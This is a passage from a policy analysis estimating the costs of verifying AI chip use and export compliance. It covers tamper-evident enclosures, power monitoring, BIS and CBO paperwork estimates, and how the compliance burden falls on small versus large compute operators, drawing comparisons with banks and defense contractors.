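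Other designs place monitors closer to the chips, where they can record the data that chips exchange or the power they draw. Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring might take one device per chip, which would mean millions worldwide. If a simple power sensor cost $200 to buy and install, fitting one to each of 100,000 chips would cost $20 million. Fitting one to each rack of 72 chips would cost about $278,000 but would miss more hidden work. Recording all the data that chips exchange would be harder, because the equipment that carries it is often proprietary or packaged with the chip and would need to be redesigned.

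Harack and colleagues think that a focused effort might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months, compared with several years for new features inside it. They add that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of monitoring networks at scale.

### Sealed enclosures and dedicated processors

The most ambitious design puts the AI chip in a locked box with a monitor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls it flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The monitor, a small "guarantee processor", reads the data and instructions going to and from the chip, checks them against agreed rules, and signs a certificate if the chip complied. One box could also hold several chips that share a guarantee processor, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

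Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that operators would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent for flexHEG in typical cases, 5 percent if a regulation requires it and 20 percent with strong support from top leaders. On a $30,000 chip, that would be $300 to $600, $1,500 or $6,000. These figures are not estimates of what flexHEG would cost. Petrie and Aarne do estimate how much of an H100's resources encryption would use, by comparing the operations it needs with what the chip can do. Encrypting the traffic between an H100 and the wider network would take about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, energy or board space. Encrypting the fast links between neighboring GPUs would take about 3 percent, and encrypting everything that goes to and from the chip's memory about 11 percent.

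Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to build the processor into the leading chip designs. They allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI, based on how quickly past generations fell behind. On these estimates, if Nvidia started in January 2027, older chips would no longer be useful for the most advanced AI 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between late 2030 and late 2034.

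Retrofitting would be faster. An operator could plug a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server or replace the network card with one that contains the processor. This may be a better fit for a small provider that buys standard servers than for a hyperscaler, which often has its own network hardware and would have to redesign it.

The enclosure could cost more to live with than to buy. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without giving an intruder a way in. Repairs are also awkward. Meta's experience training its Llama 3 model, which Cankaya and colleagues cite, suggests about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. A sealed rack of 72 GPUs would then have:

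72 × 8,760 ÷ 50,000 = 12.6 failures a year

Many failures need only a restart. If one in ten required opening the rack in front of an inspector, the visits would cost about $12,600 a year, or $175 per GPU, at the $10,000 per visit assumed earlier. The operator could instead install spare GPUs and leave the broken ones inside, but it would have to buy the spares.

A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show that someone has opened it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one that derives an encryption key from measurements of the enclosure, so that cutting into it changes the key and makes important data unreadable. A stricter version would destroy the chip when it detects tampering. A false alarm in an enclosure holding eight $30,000 GPUs could then cost the operator $240,000. Petrie and Aarne expect that a national intelligence agency could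 defeat even the best enclosures available, though they can't say what this would cost per device.

### Small beside the price of the chips?

Several of these figures suggest that monitoring use would cost little compared with what companies spend on AI. Spending €225 per GPU on hard drives and accepting a 2 percent slowdown would hardly affect whether a data center is worth building. Harack and colleagues think a serious effort could make rules on data center computing verifiable within a few years.

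The skeptics mostly doubt that cheap monitoring would catch anyone. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a rule that lets a data center run models but not train them. Its author would be confident that monitoring substantially slowed training only if it met at least one of three conditions:

- It accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation.
- It wipes the chips' memory every few minutes.
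- It re-runs enough of the output to cut hidden communication below 0.01 percent.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

Memory wiping is one example of how much development this monitoring still needs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, includes it as an additional defense. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data so that no hidden data survives. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and missed more than 100 terabytes. At a rent of $3 per chip per hour, each such wipe would cost $72 per chip in lost income, or $864 a year if the verifier required it monthly. Wiping every few minutes would be impossible at that speed. A design without disks in the rack would be faster, since disks are the slowest part to fill.

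Delaying a data center's opening to install monitoring equipment could also cost more than the equipment itself. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a typical 100-megawatt US data center a year late would cost more than $500 million over its life. If the loss is proportional, a one-month delay would cost about $42 million, which is more than the cost of a year's hard drives for Cankaya and colleagues' 100,000-GPU site. It would therefore matter a lot to an operator whether it could open first and install the equipment later.

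The hardware would probably cost as little as optimists expect, but the lowest figures cover only parts of a system that nobody has yet run as a whole against an opponent trying to cheat. The cost of leaked secrets is even harder to estimate, and one leak of a leading model could cost its developer more than all the monitoring equipment in the building. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which are relatively cheap and need no new technology, though a small group of loyal employees might keep a secret from both.

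### How small a cluster to cover

How many operators pay any of these costs depends on the size threshold. Baker and colleagues would cover operators with thousands of advanced chips, and say that limiting verification to those with hundreds of thousands may be practical. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much lower threshold in its draft agreement, which covers clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, and they want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous AI development.

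Sixteen H100s or H200s have a combined TPP of 253,312 (16 × 15,832), and eight B200s have a combined TPP of 288,000. A university department with a single modern server would therefore be over the limit.

There seems to be no public count of operators by size, but a rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose that the world has AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s, divided as follows:

| H100-equivalents per operator | Share of all chips | Average per operator | Number of operators |
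|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 80% | 640,000 | 25 |
| 2,000 to 100,000 | 15% | 10,000 | 300 |
| More than 16 but under 2,000 | 5% | 50 | 20,000 |

On these assumptions, a rule for the very largest operators would cover 25 operators, a rule that starts at 2,000 chips would cover 325, and the draft agreement would cover about 20,000. The last number is very uncertain. There would be 8,000 small operators if they held 2 percent of the chips instead of 5, and 40,000 if they held 10 percent.

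If monitoring cost each operator a fixed $500,000 a year, the 25 largest would together pay $12.5 million, or less than a dollar per chip. The 20,000 smallest would together pay $10 billion, or $10,000 per chip, to cover the last 5 percent of the world's computing power. Few would pay that much, because they could rent from a monitored cloud provider or move their servers into a shared building. If 200 operators with 50 chips each shared one site and one set of monitors, the cost would fall to $50 per chip a year, plus the cost of moving.

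Whether those last few percent are worth covering depends on how efficiently developers can train powerful models across many small clusters. If they lose little efficiency by doing so, a high threshold gives them an obvious way to avoid the rules. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that the loss is small, so their proposals have to cover small data centers too. They acknowledge that exempting weaker hardware would make an agreement much easier to carry out, but would leave a significant share of AI work outside it, at least at first.

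## Why do official estimates put the cost so low?

Official estimates are low because they leave out most of what firms spend on monitoring. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put the cost of the Chip Security Act at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, but that figure covers government staff. BIS expected its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips to add 28.3 hours of paperwork, which counts only the time spent filling in forms. Neither figure looks badly wrong for what it measures.

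### Ten officials and a $214 million threshold

CBO published its estimate on May 1, 2026, for the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved in March. It expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year. They would finish the regulations, process license applications, look for exporters operating without a license and write reports to Congress. Ten employees cost $2.4 million a year, so CBO's total of $12 million pays for five years. CBO spread this over six fiscal years, with $1 million in 2026, $2 million in each of the next four years and $3 million in 2031.

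CBO's list of tasks doesn't include a chip registry, which the June amendment would let Commerce keep, so the government's own cost could be higher under later versions. Congress would also have to provide the money separately. Without it, BIS would have to do the extra work with its current staff, and applicants would probably wait longer. The hypothetical Malaysian neocloud paid about $205,000 in interest for every 30 days that its $25 million order was delayed. If 12 such buyers each waited an extra month, together they would lose more than the ten officials cost in a year.

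The estimate also covers private firms. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, CBO checks whether a bill would impose "mandates" on them that cost more than a yearly threshold, which was $214 million in 2026. It found that the Chip Security Act contains a private-sector mandate that falls below the threshold. CBO did not estimate what location checks would cost, so this finding does not mean that firms would spend less than $214 million a year on them.

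Exporters already need a license for these chips, and current law doesn't presume that they will get one. CBO therefore doesn't count new requirements for getting or keeping a license, including requirements for security mechanisms, as mandates. In effect, they aren't mandates because a firm that dislikes them can choose not to export, though that is a poor choice for a designer with most of its customers abroad. The mandate test would give the same result even if the mechanisms cost licensed exporters $1 billion a year.

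CBO did count a duty to give Commerce information when it asks, which would fall on firms that need no license but help to produce, sell or transfer the chips. CBO expects these firms to have the information "readily available". It compares their costs with the threshold but gives no other dollar figure for them.

The mandate's cost is probably below the $214 million threshold. At $100 an hour, that amount pays for 2.14 million hours of work. If Commerce sent requests to 5,000 firms, each would have to spend 428 hours a year answering them, or nearly 11 working weeks, for the total to reach the threshold. Some resellers would need much longer than CBO assumes to find out where their chips went, but the total would still be well below $214 million.

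### How BIS counts paperwork

BIS's estimates come from a different law, the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995. A federal agency can't penalize a firm for ignoring a request for information unless the request carries a valid approval number from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. To get one, the agency estimates how much work the request will cause. The usual calculation is:

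yearly cost = respondents × responses per respondent × hours per response × hourly wage

BIS's chip rules usually stop at the hours. The January rule, which BIS (2026) published with its list of approved forms, uses these times:

| Task | Time per submission |
|---|---|
| License application | 29.7 minutes |
| Licensing and enforcement report | 10 minutes |
| Paperwork for a license exception | 5 minutes |
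| Electronic export filing | 3 minutes |
| Keeping records for five years | Less than 1 minute |

These times are averages across all kinds of exports, including many simple transactions and a few very complicated ones. In November, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) still listed 29.7 minutes for a license application.

PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Annoying Licensing Forms* summarizes a government notice on one group of export reports. BIS expected 2,224,151 respondents to spend 97,456 hours a year on them, or about 2.6 minutes each, and put the monetary cost to the public at $0. At $100 an hour, that time would add up to about $9.7 million a year. The $0 probably means that BIS doesn't expect firms to buy anything special, since agencies usually report purchases separately from staff time.

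### The 2024 plan for reports on large clusters

BIS used the same method for a proposal to make American companies report their largest AI projects, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it planned, within six months, to do either of two things:

- train a model using more than 10^26 operations
- acquire a cluster of fast-connected machines able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second

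Counting 8-bit operations, a cluster would have crossed the second threshold with about 50,500 H200s or 22,200 B200s.

After a notification, BIS would send questions about the company's security, who held the model weights and how the company had tested its models for dangerous abilities. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer, and seven days for any follow-up. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this in each of seven quarters.

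BIS estimated that all this would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. It believed that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend an average of 333 hours a year, or about 83 hours a quarter. BIS gave no wage, but at $100 an hour the annual cost would be about $33,000 per company and $500,000 in total. Eighty-three hours seems reasonable for describing tests that a company has already run. Running the tests would take far longer, and so would improving the security that the company had to describe.

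The technology trade association CCIA (2024) objected that quarterly reports would be too burdensome and asked for one or two a year, with 60 days to answer questions. If BIS's estimated hours fell in proportion, reporting once a year would save each of the 15 companies 250 hours, or $25,000. That is trivial to a company with 50,000 H200s, which would have cost $1.5 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. Either BIS's estimate was much too low, or the companies cared more about something else, such as having only a month to answer sensitive questions about unreleased models.

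BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

### Recomputing the H200 estimate

The estimate for H200-class exports to China is simple enough to check. BIS expected 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. At 29.7 minutes each:

100 × 29.7 ÷ 60 = 49.5 hours

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates a total of 28.3 hours, which works out to 17 minutes per application. BIS doesn't explain in the rule why this differs from its standard time. But in its April extension for chip designers, it expected 75 more requests for advice to take 38 hours, or about 30 minutes each, which is within an hour of the total its standard time would give.

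The discrepancy hardly matters in money, since 49.5 hours cost $4,950 and 28.3 hours cost $2,830. What matters is how little of the work either number covers. The table below applies the costs assumed in earlier sections to 100 applications, each for a shipment of 200 chips worth $5 million that waits 60 days for a license:

| Cost | Per application | For 100 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the form | $49.50 | $4,950 |
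| Gather evidence and prepare certifications (80 hours) | $8,000 | $800,000 |
| Outside lawyer | $25,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Laboratory tests | $60,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Interest at 10 percent a year | $82,192 | $8,219,200 |
| Total | $175,242 | $17,524,150 |

On these assumptions, filling in the form is about 0.03 percent of the cost. Nobody would expect a paperwork estimate to include interest, but leaving out the 80 hours is harder to justify. The Paperwork Reduction Act's definition of burden includes searching for information, and even buying and installing systems to collect it. An H200 applicant would almost certainly need more than half an hour to collect its supply data.

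The table also leaves out engineering costs, although the Malaysian neocloud needed $40,000 of software just to measure how much computing power each corporate group could use. It omits customers who leave because they dislike the questions, and lawful customers whom sellers turn away for fear of a penalty, because neither group produces a form for BIS to count.

Official estimates likewise omit duties that firms pass on by contract, such as the screening of remote users that an H200 exporter leaves to its Chinese buyer. They also omit the work of installing Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia requires of foreign neoclouds. Because that requirement isn't a government request for information, no agency has to estimate how long installation takes.

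The Bureau of Industry and Security's November remote-access rule demands "robust due diligence" on customers, so it relies heavily on this uncounted work. Morrison Foerster also advised affected companies to review their compliance procedures, supply chains, contracts and enforcement risk. The standard estimate of 29.7 minutes per license application would include almost none of this work, and it would entirely omit the work of a firm that did all the checks and found it needed no license.

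BIS also tends to count the hours added by new rules under existing estimates. It wrote of both the January and April rules that the increase in paperwork "falls within the existing burden estimates" for forms already in use. It also planned to put the 2024 reports under an existing approval for industry surveys. This is efficient for the agency, but a company facing several new rules in two years won't find the combined burden in any of them.

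### Export rules and the small-business analysis

The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires a separate check of most federal rules for their effect on small firms. The Act generally applies when an agency has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. The agency must estimate how many small businesses the rule would affect, describe what they would have to do and consider less burdensome alternatives. It can skip this if it certifies that the rule won't have a significant effect on a substantial number of small businesses.

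The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS issue export rules without a proposal or public comments, and rules issued that way are exempt from the requirement to analyze effects on small businesses. BIS relied on this for the H200 rule and the April extension, and prepared no small-business analysis for either. The H200 rule was also exempt from a 2025 executive order that makes agencies offset the cost of new regulations, because the rule's main benefit is to national security. BIS therefore didn't have to total the rule's cost for that purpose.

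The 2024 reporting proposal did go through the check, because it relied on the Defense Production Act instead of export law. Commerce certified that it would have no significant effect on small businesses, since every company over the thresholds was a "well-resourced" technology company. That was convincing for companies with clusters of 50,000 H200s. The proposal's upper limits for a small business were $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. A cloud provider charging $3 per chip per hour would reach that revenue with about 1,800 chips.

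The same argument would be much weaker for recent export rules, which apply to resellers that sell a single server and to chip designers that haven't sold a product yet. BIS didn't have to find out how many of the 20 designers it expected to approve after the April extension were small, or what a slow decision would cost them. It also didn't have to consider giving small designers a simpler form or more time.

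A small-business analysis would still have missed many of these firms. The act is meant for American small businesses, and courts have read it as covering only those that a rule regulates directly. The analysis would therefore leave out both a small cloud company in Malaysia and an American reseller whose only new duties come from its supplier's contract.

If Commerce writes the chip security rule under the same export law, that rule will presumably be exempt too. The cost analysis required by the June amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would then matter more. Commerce would have to consult private companies while preparing it, which would give small firms a chance to submit their own figures. They can already submit figures for the November rule, because BIS chose to accept comments even though the law didn't require it.

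### Does industry have better numbers?

Opponents of these rules often call them costly without estimating the cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) described the features in the Chip Security Act as "complex, costly, and unproven" in a statement that contains no figures. It also warned that the features could undermine foreign trust in American chips. Sales lost for that reason would be a cost of monitoring, possibly a large one, but the association didn't estimate them.

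The debate over the 2024 proposal was similar. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) warned that the reporting burden could fall disproportionately on open-source AI projects, which often have no clear owner to do the reporting. That concern is reasonable, but BIS can't work out from it how many projects or hours are involved. ITIF also wanted reporting to depend on a model's performance instead of the computing power used to train it. That might identify risky models more accurately, but it would require testing every model that might qualify, whereas a company can count computing operations from its own records.

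Critics can cite a specific figure, SemiAnalysis's $12.58 billion, which is the largest in the debate. But it measures the value of deals, so it can't supply what the official estimates of compliance costs leave out.

There are innocent reasons for the missing figures. Companies treat their costs as confidential, and in March no one had built the system that Congress was considering. The second reason is weaker now that Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence and must know roughly what it costs to develop and support. A trade association with a large, defensible figure for the technical cost would probably have published it, so the lack of a published figure is weak evidence that this cost is modest. It is not much evidence about lost customers, whom even the companies would struggle to count.

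## Does the burden fall harder on small firms?

Small operators that have to comply will almost certainly pay more per chip than large ones, because much of the cost is fixed. How much more is far less certain, and depends on whether each operator has to build its own system and how much extra checking a large company's many sites and customers require. Most of the rules don't apply to some very small operators, so the burden can be heaviest for slightly larger ones.

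### Three operators

This example assumes that monitoring costs every operator a fixed $1 million a year plus $20 per chip. It also assumes that a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, the price the Malaysian neocloud paid in the earlier example, and that the chip lasts five years. Its capital cost is therefore $10,000 a year.

| Chips | Fixed cost per chip | Total per chip | Share of yearly capital cost |
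|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,020 | 10.2% |
| 20,000 | $50 | $70 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | $1 | $21 | 0.21% |

The smallest operator pays 49 times as much per chip as the largest, and an extra 10 percent on its capital cost could easily make it uncompetitive. If chips lasted only three years, their yearly capital cost would be higher and that 10 percent would fall to about 6 percent. The operator with 20,000 chips is a fiftieth of the size of the largest, but it pays only $49 more per chip, or about half a percent of its capital cost.

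The result depends mostly on the $1 million fixed cost, which may be too high for a small operator. The Malaysian neocloud's fixed costs came to only about $120,000. The next table shows the result in two other cases, one where the fixed cost is a tenth as large, and one where a supplier provides the tool free and the operator spends only $10,000 a year on staff time to run it.

| Chips | $1,000,000 fixed | $100,000 fixed | Free tool |
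|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,020 (10.2%) | $120 (1.2%) | $30 (0.3%) |
| 20,000 | $70 (0.7%) | $25 (0.25%) | $20.50 (0.21%) |
| 1,000,000 | $21 (0.21%) | $20.10 (0.2%) | $20.01 (0.2%) |

With a free tool, the smallest operator pays only one and a half times as much per chip as the largest. Nvidia's tool is free for neoclouds outside the United States, so location checks there may already cost about what the last column shows. But the tool doesn't trace customers' owners or write license applications. An operator that gets its location software free but spends $100,000 a year on customer checks has roughly the costs shown in the middle column.

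### Large operators have more to check

Assuming the same fixed cost for every operator understates the costs of the largest ones. A startup with one building and five customers has little to investigate, while a hyperscaler needs legal advice in every country where it has a data center and has to fit any new check into complicated billing and sign-up systems. The figures below, again illustrative, assume $150,000 per country for lawyers and filings, $1,000 per customer check, and one inspection of each site at the earlier rates of $10,000 per visit plus $2 per chip.

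| | Startup | Neocloud | Hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Countries | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Sites | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Customers to check | 5 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Software and procedures | $100,000 | $200,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Lawyers and filings | $150,000 | $600,000 | $3,750,000 |
| Inspections | $12,000 | $90,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Customer checks | $5,000 | $400,000 | $20,000,000 |
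| Total | $267,000 | $1,290,000 | $31,750,000 |
| Per chip | $267 | $64.50 | $31.75 |

Accounting for complexity, the startup pays about eight times as much per chip as the hyperscaler, down from 49 times. The two would pay the same per chip only if the hyperscaler's bill reached $267 million, which would be an extreme case.

The number of customers can matter as much as the size of the firm. If the startup rented its 1,000 chips to 500 customers instead of five, its total cost would rise from $267 to $762 per chip.

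Legal risk also grows with the size of the order. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a penalty of twice the order's value, the expected cost for a $50,000 chip is 0.001 × 2 × $50,000 = $100, whether the order is for 1,000 chips or 100,000. But a startup that bought all its chips in one $50 million order could face a penalty of $100 million and go bankrupt, while a hyperscaler could pay it.

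### What small banks spend

No one seems to have measured these costs across AI operators of different sizes, so the best numbers come from other industries. Banks are a natural comparison because they also must identify their customers.

*Scale Matters* (2016), by Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Clark Neely, compares banks' compliance costs with their noninterest expenses, which are roughly their running costs. The article was published by the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. The data come from a survey in which state banking regulators asked banks how much they spent on compliance in 2014 in five categories: staff, data processing, accounting, consulting and legal. The comparison covers the 469 banks left after Dahl, Meyer and Neely removed unsuitable responses and banks with more than $10 billion in assets.

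| Bank's assets | Average compliance cost | Share of noninterest expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | $163,800 | 8.7% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | 2.9% |

These averages imply running costs of about $1.9 million for the small banks and $62 million for the large ones. The large banks therefore had about 33 times the running costs but spent only 11 times as much on compliance. The formula used for chips fits both groups if every bank has a fixed compliance cost of about $113,000 and pays another 2.7 cents per dollar of running costs. The fixed part would then be 69 percent of a small bank's compliance spending and 6 percent of a large one's. These figures give a sense of scale but don't prove that the costs were fixed, because a line can be fitted to any two points.

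Weaker compliance does not seem to explain why the larger banks spent less. Dahl, Meyer and Neely checked the confidential ratings that bank examiners give to management, and found that the larger banks tended to do better, if anything. They acknowledged that small banks might exaggerate their costs in a survey like this, and that the banks that responded might not be typical.

The gap may be narrower than the threefold difference in their figures. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors' *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* describes a later analysis of more than 1,000 banks from 2014 to 2016. The smallest banks spent nearly 10 percent of their noninterest expenses on compliance, about twice the share at the largest banks, which spent just over 5 percent.

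The pattern has also lasted. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) uses ten annual surveys from 2015 to 2024, each covering about a tenth of US community banks. The banks estimated how much of each type of spending went on compliance. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly averages for the smallest and largest quarters of the banks.

| Type of spending | Smallest quarter | Largest quarter |
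|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |

The difference was statistically significant in every year for every category except legal spending, where it was clear only in 2017, though the evidence for accounting in 2016 was weak. Legal costs matter a lot under new export rules, and they probably do fall harder on small AI operators. A bank's lawyers also handle loans and disputes, which grow with the business, while the legal work on a license application is much the same for 500 chips as for 5,000.

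Siems, the chief economist of the association of state regulators that runs the survey, argues for lighter rules for small banks. The paper also suggests compliance costs may have sped up bank mergers, but it doesn't test this and calls for more research on causes.

These results are probably a better guide to the direction of the effect for AI chips than to its size. The surveys cover all banking regulation, not just customer checks. A small bank may also have thousands of depositors, while an operator with 1,000 chips may have five customers. AI operators also spend far more on equipment. If an operator with 1,000 chips and a capital cost of $10 million a year spent the same $163,800 on compliance as the smallest banks, that would be 1.6 percent of its capital cost, compared with 8.7 percent of the banks' running costs.

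The surveys also leave out the largest banks. In Siems's data, a bank with $1 billion in assets was always in the largest quarter. Comparing the surveys' small and large banks is therefore more like comparing a small neocloud with a medium-sized one than comparing a neocloud with Amazon.

### Defense contractors and outside help

The US Defense Department has published unusually detailed estimates for its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a program to verify that contractors protect sensitive government information. It has three levels. The Department of Defense (2024) expected them to cost small and larger contractors the following amounts:

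| Requirement | Small contractor | Larger contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2 independent certification, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 security measures, one-time | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3 security measures, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

The department estimated that a small contractor would pay 48 percent more than a larger one for the simplest check. It assumed that the small contractor would hire an outside technology firm at $260 an hour, while the larger one would use its own specialist at $97 an hour. Small AI operators could face the same problem with export lawyers, because few employ their own.

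Independent certification costs a small contractor slightly less than a larger one because its computer systems are simpler. The department allowed for 120 hours of assessors' time at a small contractor and 200 at a larger one. But the total bills are so similar that a small firm would still pay much more per chip. Spread over three years, certification would cost an operator with 1,000 chips about $35 per chip a year at the small contractor's price, and one with 20,000 chips about $2 at the larger contractor's price.

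At Level 3 the contractor has to add new security measures, which cost a larger contractor about eight times as much as a smaller one. If monitoring AI chips required changes throughout a company's network, the cost of monitoring might also grow with company size. How evenly the burden fell would then depend on how much larger the big company was.

These predictions could well be low. The estimates for the lower two levels leave out the cost of the security itself, because earlier rules already required it. But the department's inspector general had found that contractors did not consistently follow those rules, so some would have to pay for that too. The estimates also assume that everyone passes the assessment on the first attempt.

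In its contracting rule the following year, the Department of Defense (2025) estimated that 229,818 of the 337,968 affected companies, or 68 percent, were small. Most of that total comes from assumptions. The department started with 28,164 contractors, then assumed two bidders for each contractor and five subcontractors for each bidder.

The rule exempts subcontractors that receive no protected information and contracts solely for off-the-shelf products, but it doesn't exempt companies just for being small. The department argued in 2024 that losing information does as much harm when a subcontractor holds it. A regulator could make the same argument about AI chips, since a smuggler can use an H200 equally well whether it came from a startup or a hyperscaler.

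### Why mid-sized firms might pay most

Data covering the whole US economy, however, suggest that the burden is heaviest for mid-sized firms. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang used records of the jobs at American workplaces and the tasks each job involves to estimate the share of its wage bill that each firm spends on complying with regulation. The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was about 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest.

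If the smallest firms' share is set at 100, the mid-sized firms' share is 147 and the largest firms' is about 125. On this measure, the smallest firms have the lightest burden.

Fortune (2024) gives two reasons for the peak. Some rules exempt small firms, whose costs then rise steeply as they grow. Large firms can afford specialists and reporting systems that do the work more efficiently.

An earlier version of the study, *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), which Trebbi and Zhang wrote with Michael Simkovic, put the average cost of compliance at 1.34 to 3.33 percent of a firm's wage bill from 2002 to 2014. The total was $239 billion in 2014. These figures exclude work that firms buy from outside lawyers, accountants and consultants, so they could understate small firms' burden.

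The omission probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites industry surveys that put outside advisers at 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. To match the mid-sized firms, the smallest firms would have to outsource about 32 percent of their compliance work while the mid-sized firms outsourced none. Very small firms could outsource that much, but it is far above the average in either industry.

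The study is harder to apply to AI operators than the bank surveys are. It measures wages, so it misses delays and most spending on software. The number of employees is also a poor guide to the size of a company that owns chips. An operator could have $1 billion of hardware and only 200 employees, so the peak at 500 employees doesn't correspond to any particular number of chips.

The study also averages over thousands of rules, many of which exempt small firms. There is no obvious reason why a chip rule that applied to everyone would burden mid-sized operators most, so for AI operators it matters who is exempt.

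### Who escapes the rules

Small operators get some protection under the November 2026 rule. An operator with a single site and 333 B200s can't reach the 12,000,000 TPP threshold for a data center license, even if all its customers are Chinese. It still has to tell the seller who owns it.

If keeping track of customers costs an operator a fixed $100,000 plus $20 per chip, an operator with 334 B200s, just enough to reach the threshold, would pay $319 per chip, while one with 20,000 would pay $25. So if the cost per chip peaks, it does so just above the exemption, at a company most people would still call small.

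Small operators could also lose the exemption by working together. Suppose four of them each rent 100 B200s (3.6 million TPP) to Chinese companies, then connect their data centers to sell spare capacity jointly. If linked data centers can have different owners, which is unclear, the four together provide 14.4 million TPP and exceed the threshold.

Location matters at least as much as size. An American university that runs its own chips on campus for its own researchers has almost none of the duties described so far, because it exports nothing and the location checks in the defense bill would cover only chips outside the United States. The same is true of a startup that rents out chips in Texas to American customers. Even an American data center with foreign customers now avoids most of the burden, though the 2024 draft rule on cloud customers would have changed that.

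By contrast, advanced chips going to a university in Singapore need a license, and Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule mentions no minimum quantity. At the $33,000 per application assumed earlier, a license for a single server with eight chips would cost $4,125 per chip, or about 8 percent of the purchase price. A simple application might well cost less, but the seller might decide that one server isn't worth applying for.

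The Singapore office of an American company would avoid this cost, because the seller only has to report the sale. A small American buyer can therefore face a lighter burden than a much larger Singaporean one.

### What small cloud companies have said

There is little direct evidence from small operators, and all of it is testimony. Most of it responds to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule that would have made US cloud providers verify all their foreign customers. The Commerce Department specifically asked how the rule might affect small businesses, according to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*.

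The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) replied on behalf of cloud providers, data centers, web hosts and domain-name companies, most of them small or medium-sized. It argued that a provider can't know which customers are foreign without checking all of them, including Americans. It also objected that the draft offered no safe harbor, meaning a set of steps that would guarantee compliance. Without one, it said, providers with enough money would check more than the rule required, while smaller ones would operate under "constant legal uncertainty".

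A rule could plausibly hurt small firms without showing up in their compliance budgets. A small provider might skip the extra checks that a large one pays for and run the risk of a fine. A survey of compliance spending would then understate the small provider's burden.

The coalition also thought Commerce had badly underestimated the cost of each check. Commerce expected 20 minutes and $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software, which found costs of $500 to $4,500 per customer review. For an operator with 1,000 chips and 60 customers, the difference is large:

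| Cost per check | Total for 60 customers | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| $39 | $2,340 | $2.34 |
| $500 | $30,000 | $30 |
| $4,500 | $270,000 | $270 |

The two estimates probably describe different jobs. Commerce's estimate of $39 for 20 minutes is $117 an hour, and at that rate the bank figures of $500 to $4,500 would pay for about 4 to 38 hours. That is too long for confirming the identity of someone who rents a small web server, but reasonable for tracing the owners of a private company with subsidiaries in several countries. The draft rule mostly required quick identity checks, but the November rule requires the slower work, at least for companies with complicated ownership, so the bank figures are more relevant now than when the coalition cited them.

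The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest American business lobby, also described customer checks as burdensome, "especially to small businesses". The Chamber and the coalition both opposed the rule, so they had a reason to emphasize its cost. Their view agrees with the bank evidence, but it isn't an independent measurement.

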